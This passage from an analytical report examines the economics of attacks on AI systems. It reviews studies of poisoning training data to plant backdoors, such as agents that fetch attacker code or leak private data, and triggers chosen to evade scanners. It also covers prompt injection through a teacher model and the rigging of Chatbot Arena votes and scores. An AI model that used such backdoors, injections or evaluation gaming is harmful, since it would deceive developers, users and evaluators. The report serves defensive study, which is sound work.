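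Even for software, 6.9 years may overstate how long a flaw stays secret. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, who put the average closer to one year and the range at one month to three years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls the RAND sample small and possibly unusual. It adds that the study counts public disclosure, while critics of government stockpiles worry about rivals who find the same flaw and keep quiet. For someone hoarding a jailbreak, disclosure is the more relevant risk, because it leads to a fix. AI has since made flaws easier to find. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites Anthropic's April 2026 disclosure that Claude Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of flaws on its own. Lifetimes measured before 2017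 are probably a poor guide to how long a secret flaw lasts now.

States keep zero-days, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, even mature military and intelligence hacking units still mainly use exploits that are already known.

### Attackers who avoid new work

Criminals who attack the public at large have even less reason to innovate. In *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams start from the fact that a new exploit takes work to build, while an old one takes almost none to keep using. The old exploit slowly becomes effective against fewer machines as people update their software and antivirus programs begin to detect it. A new exploit is worth building only if the *additional* machines it opens will bring in more than it costs.

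The model predicts that an attacker will need only one exploit for each version of a program, because a second flaw in the same version brings no new victims. It also predicts that attackers will prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and will replace their tools slowly.

Allodi and colleagues used records from the antivirus company Symantec, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years, to check whether successive attacks on the same machine used the same flaw. Their dataset has 2.57 million entries, each for a group of similar computers that suffered the same pair of attacks. The later attack was more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only when the two were more than two years apart. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit.

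Attackers used two flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, which the model allows only when the second exploit takes almost no work to make. The two exploits were nearly identical, with the code rearranged and the variables renamed, so the second had taken almost no work. The results for server software were less clear.

The study's full statistical model explains only about 13% of the variation in how many machines were attacked. An antivirus company records only the attacks its products recognise, which probably makes old exploits look more common than they are. The data are from 2013 or earlier and concern mass attacks, not attacks on chosen targets. Still, other work is consistent with the study's findings. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, argue that very few people in cybercrime invent new methods and that most need the skills of a small business owner,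 such as marketing and customer service. The teenagers who broke into the British internet provider TalkTalk in 2015 used a technique older than they were, though the company spoke of increasingly sophisticated attacks.

Few new attacks appear when attackers are work-averse or when they hoard attacks. A hoarder has a new attack but delays using it, while a work-averse attacker has not made one because the old one is still profitable. This matters to developers because a hoarder's new attack could arrive the day after a release, whereas a work-averse attacker would still have to build or buy one.

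Criminal markets let attackers buy tools instead of building them. A specialist can spend weeks on a tool and spread the cost over many customers, each paying a small fee. If cost is what holds attackers back, attacks should become common when someone starts selling them in a usable form, which may be long after researchers first show that they work.

### Which crimes can grow into a business

In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and ask six questions about any new crime: what has to exist before it can start, what keeps newcomers out, how it can grow, what slows that growth, why defenders fail to stop it, and what eventually limits its size. They developed the framework from case studies of past cybercrimes and hope it can also help predict which new ones will succeed.

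The table applies these questions to poisoning the data developers use to pretrain AI models, and to *LLMjacking*, the use of someone else's paid or private model access without permission, often to resell it. The answers are inferences from how the two crimes work, not findings from *Silicon den*.

| Factor | Poisoning pretraining data | Selling stolen model access |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Developers collect web pages and code that anyone can publish. | Companies pay for AI models by use, through accounts and keys that a thief can copy. |
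| Barriers to entry | Publishing is cheap, but the attacker can't see which data the developer keeps or rehearse on the real training run. | Thieves can use the methods that already work for other passwords. |
| Pathways to scale | One poisoned model could reach millions of people. | Sellers can automate the search for keys and serve many customers. |
| Bottlenecks | Someone has to pay for a backdoor that may not exist yet. | Owners cancel stolen keys, so sellers need a steady supply. |
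| Weak defenders | A well-chosen trigger is very hard to find. | Some owners may notice nothing until the bill arrives. |
| Saturation | There is no trade to saturate yet. | Cheap or free models reduce what customers will pay. |

Poisoning scales well and faces weak defences, which are the properties security researchers tend to study, but it is a poor way to make money. Suppose an attacker poisons data today, the resulting AI model comes out in a year, and the backdoor has a 10% chance of working. At r = 0.1, each dollar it might earn is worth three cents now. The potential payoff would have to be about 33 times that of a crime with the same costs that pays immediately and reliably. For a patient attacker with r = 0.01, the figure is still about 11. These numbers are invented, but they show that patience alone doesn't make poisoning attractive. The attacker also needs a good chance of success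 or a goal other than money, such as spying or sabotage.

Stolen access, which Google has already seen criminals sell, has buyers from the first day, and they can check that the key works before paying. However, the framework gives no way to weigh one factor against another, so it is easier to explain afterwards why a crime succeeded than to predict which obstacle will stop one. Predictions are therefore a better test of the framework than explanations of past crimes.

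### Predictions

1. People who want money should attack systems in operation first, especially by stealing accounts and tampering with the add-ons and packages that users install. Jailbreaks in the weeks after release should come next. Poisoned pretraining data should come last, because it pays late if at all, and outsiders should rarely bother with evaluations, where there is little to steal or sell. Thieves who break into a developer and demand a ransom for its AI model are an exception during training, since extortion pays quickly. A busy trade in poisoned pretraining data would count heavily against this prediction.

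2. Most criminals should use public jailbreaks, or slightly altered copies, for as long as these work. New techniques should spread after developers block the old ones. If criminals regularly adopt new methods within days of publication while the old ones still work, they are less averse to work than the Symantec data suggest.

3. Attacks that need skill should become common after someone sells them as a product or service, not when researchers first demonstrate them. Stolen access should be on sale well before backdoor triggers.

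4. If patient groups are hoarding jailbreaks, strong and previously unseen ones should appear soon after the release of a much more capable AI model, and more often against developers who block jailbreaks quickly once someone uses them. They should come from states or well-funded gangs more than from small sellers. A quiet period before such a release proves nothing, because it would look the same if nobody had a strong jailbreak to save.

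## Experiments on poisoned training data

Until late 2025, researchers who poisoned language models mostly assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, used 0.1%. This assumption made large models look fairly safe, because developers train them on more text. A common rule is to use 20 tokens per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights), so a model with 13 billion parameters gets about 260 billion tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. For a model like Claude Opus 5, trained on ten trillion tokens, the attacker would need about six million such documents.

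Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an outsider could get material into a web dataset. The attack on lists of web addresses, mentioned earlier, works because domains on a list expire before some developers download the pages, and anyone can then buy them. Carlini and colleagues also looked at Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, and estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of its text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, convert this to 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset. That looks too high, because Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, report that all of Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a later version. Unless the mix changed a lot between versions, both figures can be right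 only if Wikipedia articles are about 60 times as long as the average document.

### About 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch to test the assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and were trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, to vary the amount of data while keeping the model size the same. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The researchers trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents.

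The backdoor was a simple form of sabotage, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that switches off refusals can be measured only after a model has learned to refuse.

The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. The increase was above 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

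The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, or one token in about 620,000. The attack worked about as well on the largest model even though the share was more than 20 times smaller. If 250 documents were also enough to poison a training set of ten trillion tokens, the share would be one token in 24 million, but the experiments did not test training sets nearly that large.

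The attack also worked about equally well when the researchers varied the amount of clean data by a factor of four without changing the model. The ability of larger models to learn from fewer examples therefore can't fully explain why their extra clean data didn't weaken the attack.

In experiments that needed less computing power, Souly and colleagues tested other factors that might affect poisoning. They took partly trained versions of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained them to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. Putting many of them in one training batch (the group of examples behind a single update of the weights) made each less effective, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

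The stage of pretraining made little difference, as about four fully poisoned batches were enough after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 of the 143,000 batches. But at 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 examples. The number of examples an attacker needs may hardly depend on the amount of clean data, but it does depend on the behaviour and on how the poison is spread out. The figure of 250 is specific to this sabotage backdoor.

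The fine-tuning experiments gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model with public weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The researchers also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the full set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

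Formulas fitted to these results imply that with 100 times as much clean data, an attacker would need only about three to five more poisoned examples. The exact formulas are not very reliable, because small changes to the data or the fitting method can change them. The learning rate (how much each update changes the model) had a much bigger effect than the amount of clean data. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed in one test from 20 to 90.

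Some of the backdoors were easy to weaken. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success to nearly zero. Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by teaching the German-switching models to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples considerably weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training almost eliminated it in Pythia. That test favours the defender, though, because the corrective examples targeted exactly the behaviour the researchers had planted.

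Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, gives the now well-known figure of 250 tampered documents as the most needed to open a backdoor in a large language model. Souly and colleagues showed this for backdoors that make a model output gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They did not test larger models or more harmful behaviour in pretraining, and did not show that a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training.

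### From gibberish to commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed the last two gaps in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. This training followed the usual steps of training on example answers, training on human preferences between answers (including safety preferences), and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

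The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from a server the attacker controls. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The table gives the success rates after all training, with 0.1% poisoned data.

| Model size | Rare string | Ordinary file path |
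|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

A success here means that the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request. If every request were equally vulnerable, a 92.7% success rate would require only about an 8% chance per attempt. The real average can't be lower than that, but it may be much higher. This measure suits an attacker who gets many chances and needs only one success, but the 92.7% rate does not mean that the agent obeys in nine out of ten attempts.

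Safety training did not remove the backdoor. For the file-path trigger in the largest model, the success rate was 92.0% after training on example answers, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was low before safety training because the model had not yet learned the conversation format it would use as an agent. A developer who tested for the backdoor straight after pretraining could easily have missed it. Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed it either, because the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones.

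Hu and colleagues poisoned training data with either sample conversations that showed the behaviour or ordinary-looking technical documents that described it as a fact. The documents worked much better. For the file-path trigger in the largest model, their success rate was 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for the conversations. The researchers suspect that later training overwrites an imitated response more easily than a belief about what a situation requires. This is bad for defenders because the more effective documents also look more like normal text.

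These results don't extend the 250-document finding to more dangerous behaviour. Models of all three sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. At the 0.1% dose, the attacker would need roughly 500,000 short documents. The smallest dose was 2,500 documents, which contained slightly more text than Souly and colleagues' 250. At that dose, the model produced the command for 1.4% of requests containing the rare string, again counting 32 attempts each, and that figure comes from a single training run. Random variation between runs was large. At the 0.1% dose, the run that Hu and colleagues used for comparison reached 20.0%, while the average over three runs was 10.5%.

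Hu and colleagues' design makes waiting easier for an attacker. The model only learns to fetch a program from a certain address, so the attacker can wait months after the poisoning to decide what that program does, and can change it later. With the file-path trigger, the attacker also doesn't need a second point of access to activate the backdoor. But a trigger that appears in ordinary work may also appear in testing. If the company in the path is the developer, its staff could set off the backdoor before release.

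Poison that has no trigger can fade during fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% poison, the largest model's preference for the favoured brand rose by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning on clean data. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. Larger models lost more of the effect in this experiment, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiment the attack grew stronger with size. A likely reason for the difference is that clean fine-tuning data rarely includes the trigger, so it does little to remove a backdoor, while a general preference can show up in any conversation about the brands. The largest model that either group pretrained had 4 billion parameters, so it is hard to know which trend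 would dominate in a leading commercial model.

### Poisoning after pretraining

An attacker who reaches the fine-tuning data has a much easier task. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn from recordings of other agents at work. They used two standard sets of tasks, one for handling customer-service requests with software tools and one for browsing websites. The backdoor they tested made the agent send private information to the attacker.

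In the customer-service setting, the training set had about 4,000 examples. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned examples, but it worked 1% of the time with 80 and 97% of the time with 100. In the web setting, which had 45,000 examples, the attack needed about 225 poisoned examples to have any effect and worked 99% of the time with 454. These thresholds are steep, so an attack may fail completely if the attacker slightly underestimates the number of poisoned examples needed.

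Larger models were no more resistant to the attack. In the customer-service setting with 5% poisoned data, it succeeded 47% of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters and 99.7% of the time in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

Boisvert and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer downloads a model that already has a backdoor. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in customer service tasks and every time in web tasks. This was a hard test for clean fine-tuning, because a quarter to half of the examples used to plant the backdoor had been poisoned. In a separate test on a model trained with only 5% poisoned data, reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised the agent's task success rate from 35% to 45%, but the attack still worked nearly 100% of the time. The reward depended only on whether the agent finished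 the task, so training did not penalize an agent that leaked data but still finished.

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack in which a model with 3 billion parameters was trained on poisoned reasoning examples. Preference training on 10,000 clean examples of mathematical reasoning reduced the attack's success rate, but not below 50%, and made the model worse at its normal work. Clean training can weaken a backdoor, but a developer who doesn't know what to look for can't tell when the backdoor is weak enough.

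Another of Boisvert and colleagues' attacks works through web pages and requires no access to the developer's files. Many developers let a strong "teacher" model explore websites or use tools, record what it does and train a smaller model on the recordings. If the teacher visits a page with hidden instructions and follows them, its mistake becomes a training example. With 2.3% of the web examples poisoned this way, the smaller model followed the same instructions 92% of the time, compared with 41% without fine-tuning. Prompt injection during data collection can therefore make the trained model easier to attack in operation.

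In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) for coding agents can lead to an attacker's code running on a developer's computer. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes a backdoor of this general kind in models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and tests it in three coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The attacker trains the model on about 15,000 ordinary coding tasks, then uses reinforcement learning on another 100 to 200. The reinforcement learning took four data-centre graphics processors, which a small criminal group could rent.

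Simpler backdoors cost even less. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned a model with public weights for less than $100, according to *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (TechNews, 2026). *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that it took about an hour. Such a backdoor could steal data or run an attacker's code, according to *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*.

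That price would deter almost nobody from making a poisoned model. The attacker still has to get someone to use it, which means building a reputation on a model-sharing site, imitating a trusted publisher or breaking into a trusted publisher's account. But a poisoned model can benefit the attacker as soon as the first victim installs it, so a criminal who wants quick results should prefer this attack to poisoning pretraining data.

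### Screening the data and checking where it came from

Developers could try to remove poisoned examples before training. Boisvert and colleagues tested four general-purpose guard models, which flag harmful content, on their poisoned examples. The table shows the results for data that the attacker had poisoned directly.

| Guard model | Poisoned web examples caught | Clean web examples flagged | Poisoned customer-service examples caught | Clean customer-service examples flagged |
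|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean customer-service examples because they contained addresses and card numbers, which are normal in such conversations. These tools were poorly suited to the job because a poisoned example need not look harmful on its own. For example, an agent that sends customer data to an outside server may be doing a legitimate task.

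AprielGuard did better when the examples contained the hidden instructions that had misled the teacher. It caught 69% of the poisoned web examples and flagged no clean ones, but more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples still got through. In the earlier web experiment, poisoning barely worked with 225 examples and almost always worked with 454.

Filtering is generally weak against attacks that need only a small, fairly constant number of examples. If 250 are enough, the filter has to catch more than 90% of the poison when the attacker supplies 2,500 examples, and more than 99% when the attacker supplies 25,000. False alarms are less of a problem in pretraining than elsewhere, because a developer with trillions of tokens can spare 1% of them. A stricter filter than the guard models above might therefore be practical, if it can recognise the poison at all.

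Provenance checks examine where data comes from instead of what it contains. One such check uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If a dataset listed a hash beside each web address, comparing hashes would expose any page that somebody replaced after the list was made. The check would also reject a page whose owner had only corrected a spelling mistake, and it would accept a page that was already poisoned when the list was made.

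Signatures have a similar limit. They can prove who published a model, but the publisher may be the attacker or may have unknowingly trained on bad data. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) likewise notes that hashes, signatures and records of a model's origins improve transparency but don't by themselves establish that a model behaves safely. Accurate records wouldn't help against the attack through the teacher model, because the developer really did make the recordings.

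### Scanning a finished model

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models without being given the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It relies on the fact that models tend to memorise some of their training data. Microsoft's researchers found that poisoned models leak poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner prompts the model with the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation and collects the model's output. It then picks out suspicious phrases and tests each one as a possible trigger.

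When a prompt contains a real trigger, the model's attention, which determines how much each word influences the next one, concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much more predictable, because the model is about to give a fixed response. The scanner scores each phrase on these two signs and returns a ranked list. It needs no further training and doesn't need the exact phrase, since part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports this last finding and reports that even different words could activate the backdoors it tested.

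Microsoft tested models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, both clean and with planted backdoors. It describes the scanner as effective and its false-alarm rate as low, but its announcement gives no figure for either. The figures matter, because backdoored models are presumably rare. Suppose that one model in 10,000 has a backdoor and the scanner catches 90% of them while flagging 1% of clean models. It would then raise about 110 false alarms for each real backdoor it found. (These rates are invented, but a false-alarm rate of 1% would be low by most standards.)

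The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. When the trigger makes a model write insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six cases, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It also needs the model's weights, so customers can't use it on a model available only through a company's servers.

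*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) independently tested whether poisoned models leak their poisoned training data. The model had a backdoor that responded to people who sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Of the 512 texts it generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test did not use the complete scanner, and the trigger was a manner of speaking rather than a fixed phrase. Still, the result suggests that attackers might avoid detection by using this kind of trigger.

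Another reason backdoors from pretraining may be harder to find is that a long period of clean training may make their triggers more exact. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with Pythia, phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor at first, but stopped doing so after more clean pretraining. More exact triggers may make the scanner less effective, because it benefits from triggers that work approximately.

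A method called Watch the Weights compares a fine-tuned model with the version it came from, then looks for unusual internal activity while the model runs. Boisvert and colleagues found that it flagged every malicious task, but also 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of the harmless web tasks. Its baseline for normal activity came from a somewhat different set of tasks. A defender would often have the same difficulty, since the attacker chose the data and the defender has to find a clean substitute.

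Detecting a trigger when it arrives may be easier than finding it in advance. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal signals in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. However, the researchers knew the trigger and could look for signals that matched it. Switching off those signals didn't always stop the behaviour. None of these tools would find the cryptographic backdoors that are provably undetectable.

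Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to limit what an agent can do. An agent that runs in an isolated environment, with few permissions and human approval for risky commands, can do less damage whether its bad instruction came from pretraining, fine-tuning or a web page it just read. These controls don't help against poison that changes only what a model writes, such as slightly insecure code that a programmer accepts.

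### Getting the poison into the training set

The success rates so far apply to poison that the researchers had already put in the training data. Souly and colleagues assume that an attacker can change a certain number of examples, and Hu and colleagues assume that the poisoned documents end up at random positions in the dataset. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) criticizes earlier work on fine-tuning for assuming that the poison is already in the training data, since developers often select examples for quality and remove harmful ones before training.

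Graf and colleagues tried to estimate the missing probability for comments on public web pages. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted their text into saved copies of the pages and then ran the steps that developers use to prepare training data. The text survived extraction from the page in 71.9% of cases. Then came filters for length, repetition, language and quality, which 5.5% of the remaining pages passed. Multiplying the three gives

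0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13% of all pages. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try about 190,000. This is a lot of spam, but automated commenting could produce it.

The estimate may be too high, because a page can have a comment system and still block automated posts, and moderators may delete what gets through. The filters came from one public dataset, Dolma 3, and a company's private filters may be stricter or looser. Graf and colleagues also found that advertisements, another way to place text on other people's pages, hardly work, because the usual tools don't capture their content.

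It is also doubtful that 250 such comments would have the same effect as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The comments averaged about 38 words, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens and were mostly gibberish. Some developers have another model rewrite web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this, the rewriting removed the gibberish attack but kept about two thirds of the false claims in another kind of poison. The gibberish backdoor, which has the best evidence of needing only a small, constant number of documents, is therefore one of the easiest to remove by accident.

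The 0.13% figure is an average over pages that go through the same process, not the chance that an attack on a particular developer succeeds. A developer who strips out all comments would remove nearly all 190,000 attempts at once, while one with weak filters might let in many times more than 250. An attacker usually can't tell these developers apart before the model is released, and even after that, a backdoor that failed looks the same as one that never reached the training data.

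These experiments show that poisoning is feasible once the data is in the training set, but they provide much less evidence about how likely the data is to get there. If a few hundred poisoned examples can be enough, the work of writing them is a less convincing explanation for the apparent rarity of such attacks. For pretraining, the long wait and the uncertainty about which data a developer keeps are more plausible obstacles. Neither applies in the same way to a poisoned model that someone downloads and uses the same day, so a lack of attacks there would be harder to explain.

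## Experiments and audits on gaming evaluations

A test result can decide whether a developer releases a model, which model a customer pays for and how much the public trusts it. Anyone who can shift the result can influence these decisions without changing the model. Outsiders can do this when the public helps grade models. Developers can choose which results to publish, or train their models on the test questions. A model can also raise its score by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task, even if nobody intended it to.

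### Rigging a public vote

In 2025 the best-known ranking of chatbots was Chatbot Arena. A user of the site types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores. If two models have scores A and B, the first should win a vote with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the votes between them, but a model with a 17-point lead should win only 52%. Small errors can therefore change the order of models with similar scores.

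Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that keeping models anonymous does little to stop people from voting for a favourite, because each model has recognisable habits of wording. A simple classifier could tell more than 95% of the time whether a chosen model had written an answer. The researchers simulated an attack using 1.7 million past votes, so the real ranking was not affected.

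Raising the fifth-placed model to fourth took 322 rigged votes, and raising it to first took 3,127. The last-placed model needed only 381 to climb four places. However, with 129 models, a given model appears in about one pairing in 65, so the attacker had to ask 206,000 questions to raise the fifth-placed model to first.

Without defences, the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the classifier. Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and limits on use, and was adding logins and further checks that users are human. Huang and colleagues also suggest that the site could ignore repeated questions. An attacker would then have to prepare a new question each time, at about $2.20 each, or about $450,000 for 206,000 questions. This defence is weaker against a developer trying to promote its own model, because the developer can record the model's answers and recognise them at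 almost no cost.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two models also slightly changes the scores of models they have faced. An attacker can therefore promote a model by voting in pairings where it doesn't appear. In simulations with 20,000 rigged votes, this raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only when the favoured model appeared. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, where the attacker had to guess which models had written the answers, two versions of the method gained five and three places on average. The favoured models were mostly older or smaller ones well below the top, so these gains are weak evidence of whether rigging could change which model ranks first.

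Min and colleagues tried three defences. The first suspended accounts that abstained many times in a row while waiting for the favoured model, which removed 80% of the gain from the simpler attack. The second looked for accounts whose votes differed from those of ordinary users, but attackers could avoid detection by voting normally some of the time. The third discarded votes against any model that had at least a 70% chance of winning, based on past results. With this filter, the more efficient attack still gained six or seven places, instead of nine or ten. The filter also discards honest votes for the weaker model, which should occur up to 30% of the time in such pairings, so it would make a wrong ranking slower to correct.

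When Huang and colleagues published their study in January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. This fits the earlier prediction that outsiders will rarely bother with evaluations, but it is weak evidence because a rigged vote looks like an honest opinion. Developers had the most to gain from a higher rank, and some of them had an easier method that the operators allowed.

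### Publishing the best of many scores

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million votes on 243 models and found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several versions of a model in private and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google tested ten between January and March, while academic groups tested none.

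Private testing can raise a score even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is the true level plus a random error, because a different sample of users would have voted differently. Let s be the standard error, which is the typical size of this random error. If a developer tests n equal versions and publishes the highest score, then on average

published score = true level + c(n) × s,

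where c(n) is the average of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. With ten versions, c(n) is 1.54, so the best score is about one and a half standard errors too high. It avoids being too high only if all ten errors are negative, which has a chance of one in 1,024.

| Versions tested | c(n) | Average excess if s is 11 points | Average excess if s is 4.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
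| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 7 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 9 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 10 |

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard error is about 11 points, and chance alone could easily produce a 17-point gap between identical models.

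They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. Luck is a less likely explanation for a 38-point gap, so the site's users probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. A developer who picks that version would then have a score that partly reflects a real preference, but a competitor who can submit only one version can't make that choice.

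Chatbot Arena's operators disputed the size of the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects to the claim that private testing could add 100 points. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, reports that the operators simulated 50 identical versions and found negligible differences. The note puts the effect at about a tenth of what Singh and colleagues claimed.

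The operators have the better argument about how much luck alone can raise a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Luck would raise the best score among ten equal versions by 100 points only if the standard error were 65, about six times what the experiment with identical copies suggests. The operators' figure of roughly ten points for 50 versions implies a standard error of about 4.5. That is plausible for a model with about six times as many votes as the test copies had, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. But the simulation of identical versions leaves out the gain from choosing among versions that really differ.

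The operators also said that they publish only the score of the model a developer releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, replied that this misses the point, since a developer can still test dozens of versions, release the one with the highest score and quietly drop the rest. If the published score used only votes cast after the developer chose a version, luck in the earlier votes would not inflate it, but the developer would still benefit from having more versions to choose from.

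Another disagreement is mostly about definitions. LMArena objected to Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. The 8.8% covers only models whose makers publish everything needed to rebuild them. Singh and colleagues report that models with public weights account for another 29.7% of the data, for a total of nearly 39%.

Both sides have an interest in the result. More than half of *The Leaderboard Illusion*'s authors worked at Cohere, which had models on the ranking, and the paper discloses that their experience of submitting models led to the study. LMArena's business depends on people trusting its scores.

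Even an accurate score can mislead customers if the model tested differs from the one released. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, but users found it disappointing. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a likely reason is that Meta had submitted a version tuned for conversation that differed slightly from the one it released.

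### Training on the test

Developers can also improve a score by training on questions like those in the test, even without the exact questions. A developer that runs its own model for Chatbot Arena receives every question the site sends to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI together received almost 40% of all the data. To measure the possible benefit, they fine-tuned a model on a fixed amount of data and varied the share from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

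Exact test questions can leak into training data by accident. Test makers often publish their questions, other people copy them into code repositories and discussions, and developers then collect those pages when they scrape the web. A model that has memorised an answer may still fail on a new question of the same kind.

The most direct audit is to search the training data for long passages from the test. Usually only the developer can do this, and the search misses translated or reworded questions. Some test makers put a unique string in their files so developers can filter the files out. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on at least one of those files.

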